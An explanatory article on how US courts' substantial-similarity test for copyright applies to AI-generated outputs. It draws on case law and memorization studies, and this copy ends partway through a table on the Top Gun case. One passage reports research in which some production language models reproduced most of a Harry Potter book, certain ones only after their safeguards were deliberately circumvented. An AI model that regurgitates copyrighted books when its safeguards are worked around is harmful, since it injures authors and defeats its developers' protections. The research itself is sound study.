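# Substantial similarity and AI-generated outputs: why no automated metric can settle infringement

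## What has to be proved before an AI output infringes

Substantial similarity is the standard US courts use to decide whether one work takes enough from another to infringe its copyright. Courts developed it in disputes between human authors over songs, novels, fabrics and photographs, and now have to apply it to generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request. Suppose a user asks one for a picture of a fox in a raincoat and posts the result, and an illustrator complains that it copies one of her drawings. If they cannot settle, a federal judge or jury decides, and the illustrator has to prove much more than that the pictures look alike.

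The Supreme Court set out the elements in Feist v. Rural Telephone Service (1991), a case about a telephone directory: the plaintiff must own a valid copyright, and the defendant must have copied original parts of the work. The Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement*, a model instruction that trial judges in California and other western states adapt for their juries, has the same two elements. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for those states, and because so much of the entertainment industry is there, many of the leading cases are its own. Writing for eleven of its judges, McKeown (2020), in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, split the copying element into "copying" and "unlawful appropriation". With defences added, the chain of proof runs as follows:

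1. The plaintiff owns a valid copyright in the earlier work (the source work).
2. The accused output actually derives from the source work. This is copying in fact.
3. What the output took includes enough of the source work's protected expression to infringe. This is unlawful appropriation, and substantial similarity is its measure.
4. No defence, such as fair use or a licence, excuses the copying.

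The plaintiff has to prove each of the first three points by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The claim fails if any one of them is not proved. Courts have caused confusion by using "substantial similarity" both for the likeness that helps to prove copying and for the likeness that makes copying unlawful, and McKeown conceded that the Ninth Circuit had done this in its own case law. More careful opinions use the phrase only for unlawful appropriation, and use "probative" or "striking" similarity when the issue is whether any copying occurred.

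### What the copyright covers

Copyright attaches automatically when an author fixes an original work in tangible form. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction*, a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Few works fail that test, but some AI-made works have no author in the legal sense. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2023), reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Judge Beryl Howell upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that the applicant said a machine had made alone. She held that copyright requires a human author, but did not decide how much a person must contribute when an artist uses AI as a tool. If an image generator had made the illustrator's fox with no human contribution, the illustrator's claim would fail before anyone compared the pictures.

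A valid copyright covers only part of a work. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, 17 U.S.C. 102(b), denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *17.4 Copyright* adds facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Copyright protects the expression that remains, which the instruction describes as the "how" of a work as opposed to the "what". Anyone may draw a fox in a raincoat, but an illustrator can own the particular way she drew hers.

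Copyright does not protect stock material either. The trial judge in Skidmore told the jury that descending chromatic scales, arpeggios and three-note sequences were not protected, and the appeals court approved the instruction. Courts set such material aside before they compare two works, so the works can have a lot in common even if the plaintiff owns none of it.

### Copying, independent creation and intent

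Copying in fact concerns where the accused work came from. If its maker created it without using the source work, there is no infringement. The Skidmore jury heard that two people who independently create two works do not infringe "no matter how similar" the works are. Trial judges sometimes give this requirement its own label. In vLex's copy of the jury instructions in *Moonbug Entm't Ltd. v. Babybus (Fujian) Network Tech. Co., Ltd*, the judge defined "factual copying" by contrast with independent creation and listed "unlawful appropriation" as a separate element.

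Plaintiffs rarely have an admission of copying, so they usually prove it indirectly. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, proof that the defendant had access to the source work, together with substantial similarity to its original elements, raises a presumption of copying, which the defendant can rebut by proving independent creation. In Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian (1971), the defendants had access to the plaintiff's jewelled pin and the two pins were obviously alike, yet the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the defendants had designed theirs independently. The model instructions list independent creation among the defences, although it is really a denial of the second element, copying.

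Good faith is a much weaker answer. In Williams v. Gaye (2018, available on Docket Alarm), the suit over the song "Blurred Lines", a Ninth Circuit panel approved a jury instruction that infringement does not require a guilty state of mind (scienter). This matters for AI because a user can get a familiar-looking result without trying. GenLaw, a research centre on generative AI and law, describes a generated picture of an archaeologist with dark hair, stubble, a brown jacket and a shoulder pouch. The prompt mentioned neither Indiana Jones nor any of those features. A user who posted the picture could truthfully say he meant no harm, but that would not help him on the question of direct infringement.

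It may help the defendant that someone else did the copying, because the plaintiff also has to show that the defendant caused the infringement. GenLaw describes three ways to see who caused it when an AI system is involved. The user may be the active party and the system a neutral tool; the system may be active and the user something like the unwitting buyer of a pirated book; or the two may act together, like a patron and a commissioned painter. GenLaw takes the view that none of these is right for every case, and that the choice depends on the system, the prompt and the marketing. A finding that an output is too similar to a drawing therefore does not settle who is liable.

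Proof of copying does not by itself establish infringement, even when the defendant admits to copying. The tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, based a tattoo of Miles Davis on a 1989 portrait by the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik. As CLL's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict* recounts, a jury nonetheless found that the tattoo did not infringe, and a three-judge panel affirmed in January 2026. In June, Murguia (2026) ordered a rehearing of *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* before a larger, "en banc" panel and vacated the January opinion. The case still illustrates how jurors can accept copying in fact and find no unlawful appropriation.

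### Fair use is a separate question

Fair use permits some copying that would otherwise infringe, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the source work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Similarity bears on the amount taken but has little to do with why the defendant used the work or whether the use reduced its owner's sales. A book review can quote a paragraph word for word and be lawful, while a looser imitation sold in competition with the original may not be.

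The Sedlik jury decided both substantial similarity and fair use in a single trial. Mondaq's *Facts, Not Feelings* reports that the jury found the tattoo and its sketches not substantially similar to the photograph, and found the social media posts that showed the photograph and the tattoo to be fair use. The posts are more useful for interpreting a similarity report, because a post that displays the photograph itself would score very high on any measure and could still be fair use.

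Copying works to train a model and producing an output that resembles one of them are different acts, and a company may have a good fair use argument for training and a poor one for the output. But Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that whether an output is fair use can depend on how the developer assembled the training data.

### Judge, jury and appeal

A judge can end a copyright case at two points before trial. Early on, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, and the judge decides whether the facts alleged in the complaint, if true, would amount to infringement. After the parties have exchanged evidence, either side can ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

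These stages correspond to a two-part test in the Ninth Circuit. The circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity* describes an extrinsic test, an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, which a judge can apply as a matter of law to screen out weak claims. Jurors then apply an intrinsic test, asking whether an ordinary audience would find the works alike in their "total concept and feel". In Hanagami v. Epic Games (2023), a dispute over choreography, the appeals court held that a trial judge should not have dismissed the claim without considering elements such as limb movement, hand movement and tempo. In other cases, judges use the extrinsic test to screen out weak claims properly. Yonay v. Paramount, over the film Top Gun: Maverick, ended at summary judgment, as IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* notes.

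Skidmore went the whole distance. The trustee for the late guitarist Randy Wolfe sued in 2014, claiming that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied eight measures of Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". At summary judgment the judge let several defendants out but found that ownership, access and similarity needed a trial, which took five days. Jurors then answered written questions in order. Did the trustee own the copyright? Yes. Had the songwriters had access to "Taurus"? Yes. Were its original elements extrinsically similar to "Stairway to Heaven"? No. They stopped there and never reached the intrinsic test. (Here the jury answered the extrinsic question, which shows that a judge's power to decide it does not always keep it from jurors.)

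On appeal, judges review the trial judge's legal rulings closely but hardly review the jury's findings of fact. In Williams v. Gaye, the panel held that it could not review a denial of summary judgment after a full trial. One of the concurring judges in the vacated Sedlik ruling complained that this arrangement is lopsided. According to Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026), his point was that defendants can often win on appeal through the extrinsic test, while plaintiffs have almost no recourse once jurors find no intrinsic similarity. Verdicts also provide little to measure against, because jurors answer yes or no, usually without reasons, and never state how much similarity is enough.

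### How a model produces an output

A generative model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, a program adjusts them over many examples to improve the model at a prediction task, such as guessing the next word of a text or recovering an image from a noisy version. One text model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.6 terabytes of text over three and a half months. When a user types a prompt, the model computes an output in steps, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Most people use a model through a larger system, which may also screen prompts and outputs.

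Training is meant to teach a model general patterns, but a model sometimes memorizes particular works, meaning that it can reproduce them exactly or nearly. This seems to happen most readily with works that appear many times in the training set. GenLaw gives as examples Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, which the image generator Midjourney easily replicates, and Banksy's *Girl with Balloon*. Memorization does not by itself establish infringement, because a work may be out of copyright, as *Starry Night* is, and then even a perfect reproduction infringes nothing. An output that does not closely resemble any single training work infringes none of them, because courts compare works one pair at a time. The difficult cases are outputs that resemble a source work in some respects and differ in others.

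### Scores, thresholds and the claim to test

Companies that produce millions of outputs cannot have a jury review each one, so they use software. The software computes a similarity score from two works and flags the output if the score reaches a chosen threshold. One simple score for text is the share of five-word sequences in the output that also occur in the source work. A 100-word output contains 96 such sequences. If 24 of them appear in the source work, the score is 0.25, and a system with a threshold of 0.2 would flag the output. The score would be the same whether those 24 sequences were the author's own phrasing, a quotation from the Bible or a list of ingredients.

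A similar argument came up in the Skidmore trial. The plaintiff's expert testified that the two songs had the same "pitch collection", meaning that certain notes appeared in the same proportions in both openings. The defence expert, Lawrence Ferrara, replied that one might as well call "senator" and "treason" similar in meaning because they contain the same letters. A program that only counted letters would rate those two words as identical.

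Similarity scores can still be useful. A long verbatim match is strong evidence that a model drew on a particular text, and an expert may use measurements in the objective comparison under the extrinsic test. Under the intrinsic test, however, the Ninth Circuit does not allow expert testimony to guide the jury, so there is no obvious way to present a score that an expert must explain. The claim to test is therefore that a similarity score can be evidence of infringement but cannot decide the legal question. That claim would be hard to defend if someone built a measure that reliably ignored unprotected material and predicted verdicts so well that no reasonable jury would depart from its predictions.

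The law could also change to make software more useful for deciding infringement. According to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*, Sedlik's lawyer urged the en banc court in September 2026 to abolish the intrinsic test for juries, and the court had not announced a decision by early December. If the court agrees, more of the judgment will rest on objective comparison, where measurement already has a role, though someone will still have to decide which similarities count.

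## Checking whether the output was copied from the work

Direct evidence of copying, such as an admission, is rare, but AI users may leave some without meaning to. If the man who posted the fox had typed the illustrator's name and the title of her drawing into the image generator, the saved prompt would come close to an admission. A saved prompt can also help a defendant. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, suggests that someone who generated a picture himself should be able to point to the prompt he used, though he concedes that not everyone keeps their prompts.

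Without direct evidence of copying, the plaintiff relies on evidence that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. A small shared oddity can be stronger evidence of copying than a broad resemblance. If two maps misspell the same village in the same way, one mapmaker probably copied the other, even though copyright doesn't protect the misspelling.

### Access and striking similarity

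Access means a reasonable possibility that the defendant saw or heard the source work. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, a plaintiff can show access through the work's commercial success and distribution, or by proving that the work saturated a market in which both sides take part. Posting a work online may not be enough. In the Ninth Circuit's *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), Rodney Woodland alleged that the musician Lil Nas X had posted photos of himself on Instagram that were too similar to Woodland's own. The judges upheld the dismissal of his claim because, as Loeb & Loeb's *Woodland v. Hill et al* (2025) explains, Woodland needed facts suggesting that Instagram's algorithm gave the musician a reasonable chance of seeing his photos, and posting similar material did not establish that.

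A plaintiff who cannot show access can still prove copying if the works are strikingly similar. The court in Skidmore defined striking similarity as a likeness due to copying "rather than coincidence, independent creation, or prior common source". This standard is hard to meet. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit (2004) required evidence that the accused work could not possibly have been created independently, and the plaintiff's expert conceded that it could have been.

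Two cases involving closely similar works ended differently. According to the opinion on the legal database Justia, a man named Bouchat had drawn a shield, and when the Baltimore Ravens football team adopted a logo of a raven holding a shield, he and several co-workers immediately recognised it as his work. A jury found for him on the shield drawing, and the federal appeals court accepted striking similarity as one way of proving access to the earlier work. In Selle v. Gibb, a suit over the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", Maurice Gibb heard the plaintiff's melody at trial and identified it as his own song. The jury found for the plaintiff, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. The appeals court agreed with the judge because, as Cronin explains in a commentary on the case, the plaintiff had given no basis for inferring that the Bee Gees had access to his song.

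### The inverse ratio rule

For years the Ninth Circuit applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which the more clearly a plaintiff proved access, the less similar the works had to be, and vice versa. The full court abandoned the rule in Skidmore in March 2020. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020) notes that the judges were unanimous in abandoning it and that four other circuits had already rejected it. IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020) quotes the judges as writing that the rule "defies logic, and creates uncertainty for the courts". The judges also observed that streaming services have made access to most media trivial to prove, so the rule would have reduced the similarity required for almost every popular work.

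The sliding scale makes some sense if it is only used to infer copying, since someone who owned a copy of a book is more likely to have copied it than someone who never came across it. But it goes wrong when a plaintiff uses access to make up for a shortage of protected expression in the accused work, because having the opportunity to copy has no bearing on how much the defendant took. According to Justia's *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), the trial judge kept recordings of "Taurus" from the jury, although they were relevant to access, because jurors might have confused access with substantial similarity. Lemley reports that two legal scholars, Shyamkrishna Balganesh and Peter Menell, think the appeals court was wrong to drop the sliding scale. He disagrees with them about ordinary cases but expects their reasoning about proof of access to matter more with AI.

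The change has a large effect on claims about AI outputs, because a plaintiff whose work was in a model's training data has very strong evidence of access. Under the old rule, she could have argued that a loose resemblance was therefore enough. In the Ninth Circuit, she now has to show the same degree of similarity as any other plaintiff.

### Access through the training data and through the user

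Woodland could not show that his photos had ever reached the other man's screen. A plaintiff in an AI case has the equivalent problem of showing that her work was in the training data, since the training program processed everything there. Meta's Llama models were trained partly on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, so a novelist can look for her title in it. Where a developer has not disclosed its data, the model's behaviour may provide evidence. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google gave very high probabilities to distinctive passages from certain books, and concluded that the developers had very likely trained them on at least parts of those books. As in the raven case, access is inferred from a likeness too close to be accidental.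 The model may have learned a passage from a website that quoted the book, but that is still copying if the words were the plaintiff's.

A source work can also reach the output through the user's knowledge of it. If the user had seen the illustrator's fox and described it to the generator in detail, his access would support an inference of copying even if her drawing was never in the training data. This could be true even if he didn't remember seeing it. In a 1976 case about a George Harrison song, the judge found that Harrison had subconsciously copied an earlier tune. If the user had never seen the drawing but the model had trained on it, the illustrator would rely on the model's access, and would still have to show that the user or the company was legally responsible for the result. If the user had never been exposed to her drawing and the model hadn't either, the likeness is a coincidence.

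Similarity can also come from the user's prompt. If a user pastes in a long extract, the reply may repeat it, and the match then proves little about the model. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text, and weaker when someone, perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer, makes hundreds or thousands of attempts to get one infringing output.

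### How much models memorize

Access establishes only an opportunity to copy, and models do not retain most of what they train on. Cooper and colleagues measured retention using 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They moved through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly, given the text before them. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it shrinks quickly. If a model gives each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance, the whole run has a chance of 0.9 to the 50th power, about 0.5%. The researchers counted a run as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%.

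They then calculated the share of each book that was inside at least one run above a given probability. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over Llama.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, runs of 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, runs of 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, runs of 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, runs of 50% or more |
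|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, but one of them retained nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from across Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A defendant who cites a low average rate has therefore shown very little about a particular plaintiff's book. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 70B regenerate all of *Harry Potter* while supplying almost none of the text themselves, and the result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

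A low memorization figure is weaker evidence than a high one because it depends on how thoroughly the researchers tested the model. The measured share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% under a more thorough version of the test.

Companies usually add safeguards to commercial systems to stop them from reproducing protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without any attempt to defeat their safeguards, while Claude and GPT-4.1 produced it only after such attempts. Across the eleven in-copyright books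 they tried, most attempts recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies, and they may not hold for later models. But they show that having safeguards doesn't prove that a system cannot reproduce a book.

### Whether memorization amounts to copying

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. It is not sufficient because much of what models memorize is not protected, such as the phone numbers, book titles and standard product images that researchers have extracted. Some works also have only "thin" protection, which covers little beyond near-identical copying. Memorization is not necessary because an output can infringe without reproducing any one training item. Haviv and colleagues show generated pictures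 of Super Mario that, as far as they know, match nothing in the training data. He is still recognisable, and copyright protects a distinctive character in new poses and settings.

The Mario example does not do away with copying in fact, since the generator presumably learned what Mario looks like from pictures of Mario. What it rules out is a shortcut. A developer who searches the training data for a near-duplicate of an output and finds none has not shown that the output is independent of the source work. Haviv and colleagues would have evaluators ask four questions of an output:

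- Is it substantially similar to protected expression?
- Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
- Does the similarity persist across varied prompts?
- Would similar outputs arise without access to the original?

A likeness that persists however the user words the request probably comes from the model, while one that appears only after a detailed description may come from the user. It is harder to tell whether the likeness depends on the model having trained on the work, because that calls for a comparison with a model that never did.

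A separate dispute is whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. If it is, a developer might infringe by distributing the model, even if no user ever obtained the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define a model as having memorized a specific piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They argue that such a model meets the Copyright Act's definition of a copy, which covers any object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work "with the aid of a machine or device". People also need a machine to see the image in a JPEG file. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, and Congress gave composers rights over the rolls the next year.

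The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of argument by suggesting that a toothpick infringes too, since someone with an exact measurement of its length and a suitable code could read a newspaper article from it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a toothpick has no connection with the article, whereas a model is useful because training encoded features of the data in it. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model contains information about its training data but deny that this makes it a copy. They compare a memorized work to an encrypted file for which nobody has the key. They argue that a PDF reader opens any file, whatever its contents, whereas extracting a work from a model is unreliable and draws on what the person doing it already knows. They note that some researchers obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from it.

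That comparison is persuasive for the many books that researchers can recover only in fragments. It is much less persuasive for *Harry Potter*, because Llama 3.1 70B produced a 304-page book and the researchers contributed almost none of it. A German court agreed with Cooper and Grimmelmann's view in a suit by the music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI, but the ruling was under appeal as of January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The dispute matters less when judging a single output, since both sides judge the output separately from the model.

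### When similar prompts produce similar outputs

Suppose two people each ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach. Lemley, whose example this is, expects the pictures to be somewhat alike although neither person has seen the other's. The resemblance comes from the shared idea and from what the model associates with the words. He concludes that similarity will become much weaker proof of copying and that access will have to do more of the work. Prompts are short, so two people can easily write the same one, and they are usually private, so one user rarely has access to another's. Even virtually identical images may not prove copying. (Lemley was representing the image-generation company Stability AI in copyright suits at the time, and he says the views are his own.)

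Lemley is writing about two AI users, whose copyright, if any, lies in the creative parts of their prompts. If the illustrator had generated her fox, his argument would apply in full. If she drew it by hand and the drawing was in the training data, the model cannot be dismissed as a neutral common source, because the output may resemble her fox as a result of what the model learned from it. Part of his argument still applies, because a generator trained on thousands of foxes in raincoats will tend to produce the features they share, such as a yellow coat and a puddle. A match on those features is poor evidence that anyone copied her. A match on the odd patch she drew on the left sleeve is much better evidence.

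### Why long exact matches are strong evidence

Lemley imagines a lawsuit, Shakespeare v. Infinite Monkeys, which Shakespeare ought to lose because the monkeys typed his plays without copying him. With text, a program can estimate how plausible it is that a match arose without copying. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on books published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they checked about 62,000 runs of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words each. Leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations, only one run had at least a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of appearing word for word.

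When a model produces several dozen consecutive words of a novelist's distinctive prose, chance is not a plausible explanation. Programs are more useful here than at any later step, because they can search thousands of books for a match, which no jury could do, and a match bears directly on whether copying happened. They are less useful for pictures and melodies, where similarities are often looser and the odds of coincidence are harder to estimate. In Selle v. Gibb, the court found insufficient proof of copying even though one of the Bee Gees had mistaken Selle's melody for the band's own.

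Even when a long passage matches exactly, both texts may have drawn on a common source. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a model that its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model gave high probabilities to a few passages, including one from the King James Bible and one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, both of which Coates quotes. A program that compared the model's text with his book would find those matches, but someone would still have to notice that Coates did not write the words.

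## Separating protected expression from ideas and stock material

Almost every work mixes parts that its copyright covers with parts that it does not, such as the Bible verses and borrowed speech in Ta-Nehisi Coates's book. Courts set the unprotected parts aside before they compare two works, a step called filtration. Anyone may copy those parts, even word for word.

### Levels of abstraction

Quotations are easy to set aside because someone else wrote them. Ideas are harder to set aside because they are in the same words as the author's expression of them. The classic treatment is the Second Circuit's decision in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation* (1930). Anne Nichols, who wrote the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, sued the studio over its film *The Cohens and the Kellys*. In both works, a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, and the families make peace after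 grandchildren arrive. Judge Learned Hand thought the film too unlike the play to infringe.

In *Nichols*, Hand pointed out that the same play fits many descriptions, some more general than others. The most detailed is the full dialogue. Leaving out the dialogue gives a scene-by-scene account, and leaving out more gives a plot summary, until all that remains is "a marriage reconciles two hostile families". At some point the description becomes so general that it states only an idea, which anyone may use. Hand wrote that nobody had ever been able to fix that boundary and nobody ever could. Thirty years later, in a case about fabric designs, he concluded that decisions "must therefore inevitably be ad hoc". The Ninth Circuit quoted *Nichols* in the Top Gun case, *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp.* (2026), 95 years after he wrote it.

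Two people can accurately describe the same pair of works as very alike and as hardly alike if they compare them at different levels of detail. The same is true of software. A program that matches strings of words compares works at the most detailed level, and one that matches plot summaries compares them at a much more general level, but neither level is the legal boundary between ideas and protected expression.

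### From facts to a procedure

In Feist, the telephone-directory case, the Supreme Court applied the same thinking to facts. Rural, the plaintiff, had planted fictitious entries to catch copiers, and some turned up in Feist's directory. The copying was clear, but Feist still won. The Court held that nobody is the author of a fact and that the work of collecting facts does not change this. Rural could have owned an original selection or arrangement, but it had simply listed its subscribers alphabetically.

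The Second Circuit turned filtration into an explicit procedure in Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), a software case. A programmer had used Computer Associates' code in a program for his new employer, Altai. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the program without seeing that code. The appeal was about whether the structure of the rewritten program was still too similar. The court set out three steps:

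1. **Abstraction.** The court breaks the source work into levels, in this case from the program's overall purpose, through its modules, down to individual lines of code.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, the court removes ideas, elements that efficiency dictated, elements that outside factors such as hardware required, and anything in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** The court asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how important that part is to the source work as a whole.

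The rewritten program did not infringe. The procedure suits software because programs are built in layers and engineers can testify about which choices the programmers were free to make. In cases about other kinds of work, judges filter less formally but exclude much the same material.

### What the courts remove besides ideas and facts

*Scènes à faire* ("scenes that must be done") are the stock features that people expect in a work on a given subject, such as a car chase in a spy film or a creaking door in a haunted-house story. What counts as stock depends on the genre, so a creaking door that is ordinary in a ghost story might be original in a cookbook.

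Merger applies when an idea can be expressed in so few ways that protecting the expression would also protect the idea. Kalpakian, a leading Ninth Circuit case on merger, concerned jewelled pins in the shape of bees. The defendants had designed their pin independently, and the judges also thought that the idea of a jewelled bee pin could not be separated from its expression, so the plaintiff could not stop others from making such pins.

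Public-domain material has no copyright, usually because the copyright has expired. In 2026 the public domain includes almost everything published in the United States before 1931. A character can be partly in the public domain. In 2014 the Seventh Circuit held that anyone could use Sherlock Holmes as he appeared in the early stories, although ten late stories were still in copyright. Writers still had to avoid original details that Conan Doyle first added in those ten.

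### Protection for combinations

Courts protect an original "selection and arrangement" of elements that aren't protectable on their own, such as words, musical notes, or the individual events of a plot. In Skidmore, the Led Zeppelin case, the Ninth Circuit required the elements to be "numerous enough" and their arrangement "original enough" for the combination to be an original work. The plaintiff must then show that the defendant's arrangement is substantially similar to hers.

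This makes filtration more complicated than deleting items from a list. A court that discarded every unprotectable event in a novel would have no plot left to compare. The judges in Yonay explained that a court may still consider such events as parts of a larger pattern, but that the two works must share that particular pattern, not just the events, however many there are.

### Thin and thick protection

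How similar a work must be to infringe depends on how much freedom the original author had. The Ninth Circuit has contrasted the few ways of painting a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas with the "gazillions of ways to make an aliens-attack movie". Protection for the painting is thin, so a copy must be "virtually identical" to infringe, whereas the film gets broad protection and substantial similarity is enough.

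In a 2003 case, a photographer took product shots of a vodka bottle, and the defendant's pictures of the same bottle looked much like his. The court found no infringement because there are few ways to take an acceptable product shot, and subtle differences in lighting, angle and background were enough to distinguish the defendant's pictures. Suppose a program gives a similarity score of 0.9 both to two photographs of one bottle and to two paintings of an imaginary city. The second painting may well infringe even though the second photograph may well be lawful, so no single threshold would be right for both pairs.

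### News, photographs, characters and music

Much of a news report is unprotected because anyone may repeat the events, but the reporter's way of telling them is protected. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel's *Elements of Style* (2024) cites a 1921 decision that a bare recital of facts has no copyright but that a report does in so far as it involves "authorship and literary quality and style". Copying only a small share of a newspaper's output does not excuse taking protected expression. In a 1999 case, the Second Circuit found that a business-information company had taken expression from twenty articles in a Japanese newspaper. The company argued in its defense that the newspaper published 90,000 articles a year, but the court rejected the argument.

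A photograph's protected and unprotected elements are harder to separate. In 1984, Jacobus Rentmeester photographed Michael Jordan leaping toward a basketball hoop in a pose based on ballet. Nike paid $150 to borrow transparencies of the picture, commissioned its own photograph of Jordan in a similar leap, and later made its "Jumpman" logo from that photograph. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), the Ninth Circuit accepted that Rentmeester had plausibly alleged copying and gave his photograph the broadest protection a photograph can receive, but still upheld the dismissal of his claim.

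They reasoned that nobody can own a pose, a camera angle or a lighting technique on its own, and that a photographer owns only the way he combined them. They then compared the combinations:

| Element | Rentmeester's photograph | Nike's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's limbs | Bent, suggesting forward movement | Straight, suggesting upward movement |
| Setting | A grassy knoll under a cloudless blue sky | The Chicago skyline at dusk or dawn |
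| Hoop | On a tall pole, apparently out of reach | Easily within reach |
| Jordan's place in the frame | Small and left of centre | Centred and dominant |
| Sun | Large, in the lower right corner | Not in the picture |

The majority concluded that Nike's photographer had taken the concept and expressed it differently. They wrote that if he had copied the details of the pose, a jury might have been able to find infringement even with a different background and lighting. Judge Owens agreed with them about the law and the logo, but thought the case over Nike's photograph should have continued. He stressed the pictures' similarities, including the pose, the low angle, the silhouette and the lone hoop. The judges agreed about what to filter but not about whether enough similarity remained for a jury to consider.

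With fictional characters, the protected expression may be spread over many works. DC Comics v. Towle (2015) was about a man who built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright protects a character that meets three conditions:

- The character has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
- It is "sufficiently delineated" to be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears.
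- It is especially distinctive and has some unique elements of expression, so a stock character does not qualify.

The Batmobile met all three, although its appearance had changed over decades of comics, television and film. A generated Batmobile, like the generated pictures of Super Mario, could therefore infringe without closely matching any one earlier picture. The approach can also protect too much. In 1995 a trial court found that a Honda commercial with a suave, tuxedoed hero probably infringed the copyright in James Bond, relying on traits drawn from sixteen films. Sobel thinks the decision was wrong because the films and the commercial shared mostly ideas. He adds that a commercial can make viewers think of Bond without copying him.

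The Ninth Circuit has said that music, unlike a novel, cannot be sorted into five or six elements, because it consists of a large array of elements, some combination of which is protectable. In 2000 the court upheld a jury's verdict against the singer Michael Bolton that rested on a combination of five unprotectable musical elements. In Skidmore it warned that a plaintiff cannot win by breaking a song into common elements and then finding them in another song, in a different aesthetic context. Five shared elements may therefore be enough in one case and not in another, depending on whether they form the same pattern.

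### Working through the Top Gun case

In 1983, *California* magazine published "Top Guns", Ehud Yonay's article about the Navy's school for fighter pilots. Paramount bought the rights and made the film *Top Gun*. After Yonay died, his widow and son ended the agreement, and they sued Paramount when it released the sequel, *Top Gun: Maverick*, in 2022. The copyright appeal depended only on unlawful appropriation. The judges compared the works using the usual categories for literary works, which are plot, sequence of events, characters, dialogue, themes, mood, setting and pace. The table lists the main similarities the family claimed.

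| Claimed similarity | Why the court set it aside |
|---|---|
| The F-14's wings sweep back, allowing a short takeoff | The F-14 is a real plane with movable wings |
| Elite pilots go through demanding training and are then deployed | The real school works this way |
| Pilots are "jocular, confident, competitive" | The traits are too general to protect |
| The phrase "fight's on" | Real pilots say it before training exercises |
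| The characters' speech is droll and technical | The description is too general to protect |
| Nostalgia for a simpler time | Nostalgia is an idea |
| Desert, ocean and beaches | The school was in San Diego |
| Flying scenes alternate with quiet scenes on the ground | Pilots in training spend time in both places |
| A bar has a brass bell, and rule-breakers buy a round | These are facts about the programme |

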